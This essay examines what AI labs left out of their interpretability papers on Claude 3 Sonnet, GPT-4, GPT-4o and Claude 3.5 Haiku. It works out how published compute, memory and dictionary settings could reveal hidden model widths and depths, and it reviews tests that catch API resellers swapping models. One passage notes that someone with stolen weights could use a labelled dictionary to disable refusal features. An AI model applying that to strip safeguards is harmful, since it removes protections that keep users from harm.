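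Newer identification methods work from text alone and are used mainly to catch resellers who advertise one model and serve a cheaper one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites a study in which about 45.8% of the tested API endpoints failed an identity check, including one sold as GPT-5 that resembled the small open model GLM-4-9B. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one request per prompt, and evaluates it on models that had been replaced, fine-tuned or compressed to lower numerical precision.

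*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a service is running the model it advertises. The method uses questions at the edge of what the model knows, where even its wrong answers are repeatable, and compares the service's answers with those recorded from a trusted copy. Across 16 commercial endpoints, it caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money, and it raised no false alarms in 16 controls. In a field test, 7 of 28 endpoints gave answers inconsistent with the model they advertised. Once the reference answers exist, checking a service that claims to offer GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67. The check needs no log-probabilities, but it does not estimate GPT-6 Astra's width.

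## What the laboratories withheld and whether the published numbers give it away

OpenAI no longer gives customers the output scores that once revealed the width of its models, at least for its newest ones. The companies' own papers are therefore the main source of structural details. The table compares the four main studies. "Stated" means the company has published the detail, "derivable" means a reader can work it out from published numbers, and "unknown" means neither.

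| | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown, minimum derivable |
| Width | unknown | unknown, loose limits derivable | unknown | unknown |
| Weight count | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Layer studied | stated: halfway | stated: five sixths | stated: middle | stated: all MLP layers |
| Tokenizer | unknown | stated | stated | partly stated |
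| Amount of pre-training text | unknown | unknown | minimum derivable: 136 billion tokens | unknown |
| Plot units | stated for some plots only | stated, but compute is relative to GPT-4's | stated, but steering is relative to activation length | stated, but without layer numbers |
| SAE or transcoder settings | stated | mostly stated | stated | partly stated |
| SAE or transcoder weights | not released | not released | not released | not released |
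| Code | none with the paper | released | released for data preparation | released for viewing graphs |
| Feature viewer | released | released | examples in the paper | released, with graphs |

OpenAI publishes the tokenizers for GPT-4 and GPT-4o in an open-source library called tiktoken, so outsiders know exactly how both models split text. In other documents, Anthropic and OpenAI name the kinds of text they used to pre-train Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, but not how much they used.

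Someone who wants to train a similar dictionary on their own model can find most of the settings in these papers.

### Anthropic's stated reasons

In the Sonnet study, Templeton and colleagues say Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". They say this is why, for example, the paper omits the model's size, leaves units off some plots, and uses a simplified tokenizer.

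They also don't explain why the paper's text samples use a different tokenizer from Sonnet's, but it was probably to hide where Sonnet splits words. The samples colour each token by how strongly a feature responds to it, so the real tokenizer would have shown those splits. Anthropic was less strict about this a year later, when it mentioned some of the special tokens in Haiku's tokenizer.

Templeton and colleagues left this passage unchanged when they reposted the paper in 2026, although Anthropic had released several newer versions of Sonnet by then. OpenAI has been less secretive about old models in at least one case, when it let Carlini's team publish the widths of three models it had already deprecated.

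The paper refers readers to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) for more on decisions about what to publish. The essay divides the company's research into three kinds. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general and includes work on efficiency. Alignment capabilities research develops ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Alignment science, which includes interpretability, checks how well those methods work. Anthropic generally doesn't publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

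The essay doesn't mention tokenizers, plot units, or whether to disclose Claude's size. It warns that rapid progress could set off competitive races, but doesn't give Anthropic's own competitive position as a reason for secrecy. It therefore supports only the safety part of the stated reason.

Even that support requires some interpretation. A study of Sonnet's features is alignment science, but Sonnet's design came out of capabilities research, and the essay has no rule for a paper that involves both. Publishing the method but not the design seems a natural compromise.

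How much the omissions slow anyone down is a separate question. The essay names training data, computation and better algorithms as the main ingredients of progress. If Anthropic published both a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, rivals would learn how the company divides computation between the two and could copy that split. They would learn less from the size alone, and very little from the width alone, as Finlayson and colleagues argued when they measured gpt-3.5-turbo.

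### What the missing units protect

Leaving the units off a plot looks like a minor omission, but it may be what keeps Sonnet's width secret. The paper doesn't make the following calculation. An autoencoder has 2 × features × D weights, so at the usual six operations per weight and token, training it takes:

operations ≈ 12 × features × D × tokens

Templeton and colleagues give a dictionary size of 1,048,576 features for Sonnet, so a reader would need only the training compute and the number of tokens to find the model's width. For example, if a fully labelled plot showed that training this dictionary on one billion tokens took 9.66 × 10¹⁸ operations, dividing by the known factors would give a width of 768, the same as GPT-2 small's. Apart from the dictionary size, the numbers in this example are invented.

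The same approach works on cross-layer transcoders, whose training compute also depends on the model's depth. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with five million features for Google's Gemma 2 9B on three billion tokens would take 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, or about 3,844 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. The formula used earlier for the 2B model then gives about 76,700 for D × (1 + depth/2), where D is the width. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so the estimated width is 3,485, which is within 3% of the true width of 3,584.

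Publishing the compute used to train Haiku's transcoder would have revealed just as much to anyone who knew Haiku's depth. That may be why the paper gives this figure only for transcoders trained on Google's open models.

In their GPT-4 study, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the problem by giving an autoencoder's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pre-training compute. A reader who knew the number of features and tokens for one point on their curve would still have two unknowns, GPT-4's width and its pre-training compute.

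### What the companies released

OpenAI released code, autoencoders for GPT-2 small, and a viewer for the features of both GPT-2 small and GPT-4. It did not release the GPT-4 autoencoder and gave no reason in its announcement.

Releasing the autoencoder would have disclosed GPT-4's width, and OpenAI could not easily have disguised it. Rotating all the directions together or padding them with extra entries would not change how many are independent, and an outsider could have found the width by counting the independent ones. The 2024 measurements were made the same way, using lists of output scores.

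Even a summary of a dictionary can hint at the model's width, because random directions overlap less in a wider space. Wang and colleagues report that the ten features they studied in GPT-4o overlap significantly more than random features do. If random features typically overlapped by 0.01, the 1/√D rule would suggest a width of around 10,000. The estimate would be rough, because an autoencoder's directions aren't spread evenly. If they cluster in part of the space, they overlap more, and the estimate is too low.

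The companies have also become more careful about the text they use to illustrate features. The examples in the Sonnet paper come from the autoencoder's own training data. Some look like web forum comments, with a row of dashes and a username before each one, and others look like film dialogue. Sonnet's pre-training data closely resembled the autoencoder's, so these snippets are weak evidence of what Sonnet was trained on.

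In 2025, both companies used public text to illustrate their models' features. Lindsey and colleagues took their examples for Haiku's features from open-source datasets. Wang and colleagues illustrated GPT-4o's features with WebText, a collection of web pages that OpenAI first used for GPT-2, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of a million chats. They state that the autoencoder was pre-trained on different data. Readers can therefore learn nothing about GPT-4o's training data from the examples.

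Public examples help outsiders because anyone can run the same text through an open model and look for a similar feature. But they can also make a feature's label less accurate. If the feature responds mainly to a kind of text that is rare in public collections, even its strongest examples there may represent it poorly, and researchers may name it after a side effect.

In their work on Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues shared guidance on building transcoders, pseudocode for pruning graphs, and the code for the graph viewer. Readers can explore Haiku's graphs in detail, but only for prompts that Anthropic chose. Anthropic later released a library that draws graphs for new prompts, but users can't run it on Claude because they don't have its weights.

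### Whether outsiders can check the results

The best practical argument for withholding the architecture is that a company required to disclose it might not publish its studies at all. Outsiders would then know less about both the method and the model.

One could also argue for keeping the dictionaries private on security grounds, although none of the four papers makes this argument. Someone who stole a model's weights could use a labelled dictionary to find the features involved in refusing harmful requests and switch them off. I doubt this adds much risk, since the thief could also remove refusals by fine-tuning.

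Outside researchers have to take a lot on trust. In a footnote to its 2023 essay, Anthropic writes that "nominal (e.g. API) access" is not enough for interpretability research, and uses this to argue for building large models itself. By the same argument, a university researcher with a paid Claude account can't check what Anthropic reports about Claude's internals.

The viewers let a reader look at stored examples for a GPT-4 feature and decide that its label is wrong. To find out whether the feature misses cases it should cover, the reader would have to test it on new passages, which the viewers don't allow. The reader also can't repeat a steering experiment or try it at another strength.

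The selection of prompts is another difficulty. Anthropic roughly estimates that its graphs give insight for about a quarter of prompts. An outsider with access to the model could replace that estimate with a measurement by tracing 100 prompts drawn at random, but only Anthropic has the access to do this for Haiku.

Work on open models can fill part of the gap by showing that the method finds sensible circuits and that they recur in other models. According to *ADAG*, researchers have traced the state-capitals circuit by hand in a second closed model as well as in Haiku and Llama. But work on other models could not reveal a mistake specific to Haiku, such as a mislabelled feature.

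Most of what outsiders need to check a laboratory's interpretability findings has little to do with architecture. Knowing that Sonnet had, say, 60 layers would not help anyone decide whether its deception feature represents deception. Outsiders lack a way to run their own tests, which a company could provide without publishing its architecture. For example, it could offer a service that accepts any text and returns the active features with rounded strengths. The rounding would matter because enough exact strengths might let someone recover the model's width, much as exact output scores once did.

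### GPT-4's depth from a fraction

The papers on GPT-4 and GPT-4o contain other settings that might reveal the models' dimensions. None of the inferences below comes from the papers, and each depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

Gao and colleagues recorded GPT-4's activations five sixths of the way through the network. If the fraction is exact, the number of layers must be a multiple of six, which would leave only 13 of the 81 whole numbers from 50 to 130.

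One example in the paper supports reading its fractions as exact. The researchers used "layer 8" of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and described it as three quarters of the way through. That is exactly right if the layers are numbered from zero, as programmers often do, because layer 8 is then the ninth of 12. If they are numbered from one, layer 8 is two thirds of the way through.

But the researchers used "five sixths" for a whole series of models built like GPT-4, from very small ones up to GPT-4 itself. The fraction can be exact for all of them only if every model in the series has a number of layers divisible by six. OpenAI may have designed the series that way, or the researchers may have taken the nearest layer. In a model with 64 layers, the nearest is the 53rd, which is 82.8% of the way through and could reasonably be described as five sixths.

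Other published layer positions are certainly rounded. Google's Gemma Scope 2 studies a layer 85% of the way through each model, which in the 62-layer model would be layer 52.7. A multiple of six is therefore only a reasonable guess for GPT-4's number of layers. Similarly, the "middle layer" of Sonnet or GPT-4o weakly suggests an even number of layers, which would be unsurprising anyway.

### A setting that would make GPT-4o tiny

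OpenAI's auxiliary loss against dead features uses a chosen number of them to help reconstruct the error. In one appendix, Gao and colleagues give this number as "typically" 512. In another, they write that they choose a power of two close to half the model's width, such as 512 for GPT-2 small.

Wang and colleagues list 512 for GPT-4o as well. If they followed the rule, 512 is the power of two nearest to half of GPT-4o's width, so half the width would lie between 384 and 768, and the full width between 768 and 1,536.

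It is hard to believe that GPT-4o has a width of only 1,536. A dense model with that width and standard proportions would have only about 2.8 billion weights, even with 100 layers. OpenAI's babbage-002, one of the small older models that Carlini and colleagues measured, has the same width, and GPT-4o is far more capable.

More likely, 512 was a default that nobody changed. Gao and colleagues say that training isn't very sensitive to this setting, so there was little reason to adjust it for each model. If so, the number contains no information about GPT-4o's width.

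### Dictionary sizes and powers of two

The dictionary sizes offer another way to infer Sonnet's width. Arditi and Chen's dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B has exactly 32 times as many features as the model has dimensions. If Anthropic also chose whole multiples of the model's width, Sonnet's width must divide evenly into 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432. All three are powers of two, so the width would also be a power of two, such as 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384.

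OpenAI's work on GPT-2 small shows why it is unsafe to infer a model's width from the sizes of its dictionaries. Several of OpenAI's dictionaries for that model have 131,072 features, about 170.7 times the model's width of 768. The researchers evidently chose a convenient power of two without regard to the width. Anthropic may have done the same, in which case its dictionary sizes are compatible with any width.

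### An upper limit from computer memory

Gao and colleagues report splitting their largest GPT-4 autoencoder into 512 parts ("512-way sharding"), presumably one per processor. Each part had to fit in a processor's memory, which limits how wide GPT-4 can be.

If "16 million" means 2²⁴, each processor held 32,768 features. Every feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector of length D, so that makes 65,536 × D weights. The researchers used an optimiser called Adam, which stores two extra numbers for each weight, and they also kept a running average of the weights. At four bytes per number, each weight takes up 16 bytes:

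memory per processor ≈ 65,536 × D × 16 bytes ≈ 1.05 million bytes × D

The paper doesn't name the chips. If each had 80 gigabytes of memory, which was common for large training runs at the time, D must be below about 76,000.

Training also needs memory for a gradient for every weight, which at four bytes each lowers the limit to about 61,000. The researchers mostly used batches of 131,072 tokens. If each processor stored its features' scores for a whole batch, also at four bytes each, they would take another 17 gigabytes and lower the limit to about 48,000. But a program can store numbers in fewer bytes or process a batch in pieces, so 76,000 is the safer figure.

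All these limits are too high to be useful. GPT-3, whose dimensions OpenAI published, has a width of 12,288. At a width of 76,000, a single dense layer of standard proportions would have about 69 billion weights.

OpenAI's use of 512 processors is not evidence that GPT-4 is unusually wide. If 256 had been too few, the model's width would have to be above 38,000, more than three times GPT-3's. But OpenAI may have used more processors than it needed, because extra processors also make training faster, and the paper describes a good deal of work on speed.

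### A lower limit from the number of active features

The scaling law for GPT-4's autoencoders gives a rough lower limit on the model's width, because the law holds only while k, the number of active features, is small compared with that width. In GPT-2 small, OpenAI's autoencoders began to behave differently at k = 256, a third of the width, and the scaling trends had clearly bent by k = 512.

For GPT-4, the researchers fitted their law to values of k up to 512. If the trend also starts to break at a third of GPT-4's width, and had not done so by 512, the width must be at least 1,536. The same ratio may not apply to both models, but few people would expect GPT-4 to be narrower than this.

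### Remarks about the type of layer

The GPT-4 paper mentions mixtures of experts only in its suggestion, described earlier, for training autoencoders with less compute. This isn't evidence that GPT-4 is itself a mixture of experts, because the idea doesn't depend on how the model under study is built. Others later tried it on GPT-2 small, which is a dense model.

A less conspicuous detail is slightly more informative about structure. Except where noted, Gao and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the residual stream just after a normalisation step, and folded that step's weights into the attention weights. If this applies to GPT-4, its layers rescale the vector before attention, as GPT-2's do. That was the usual design for large transformers by then. It doesn't help distinguish a dense model from a mixture of experts, because the experts replace the MLP and leave attention unchanged.

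### What the limits allow

Knowing that GPT-4's width is between 1,536 and 76,000 does little to narrow down its number of weights. If the model is dense and has 60 to 120 layers (the layer range is a guess), the usual rule of 12 × depth × width² gives between 1.7 billion and 8.3 trillion weights outside the embedding, nearly a 5,000-fold range. If GPT-4 is a mixture of experts, the total could be higher.
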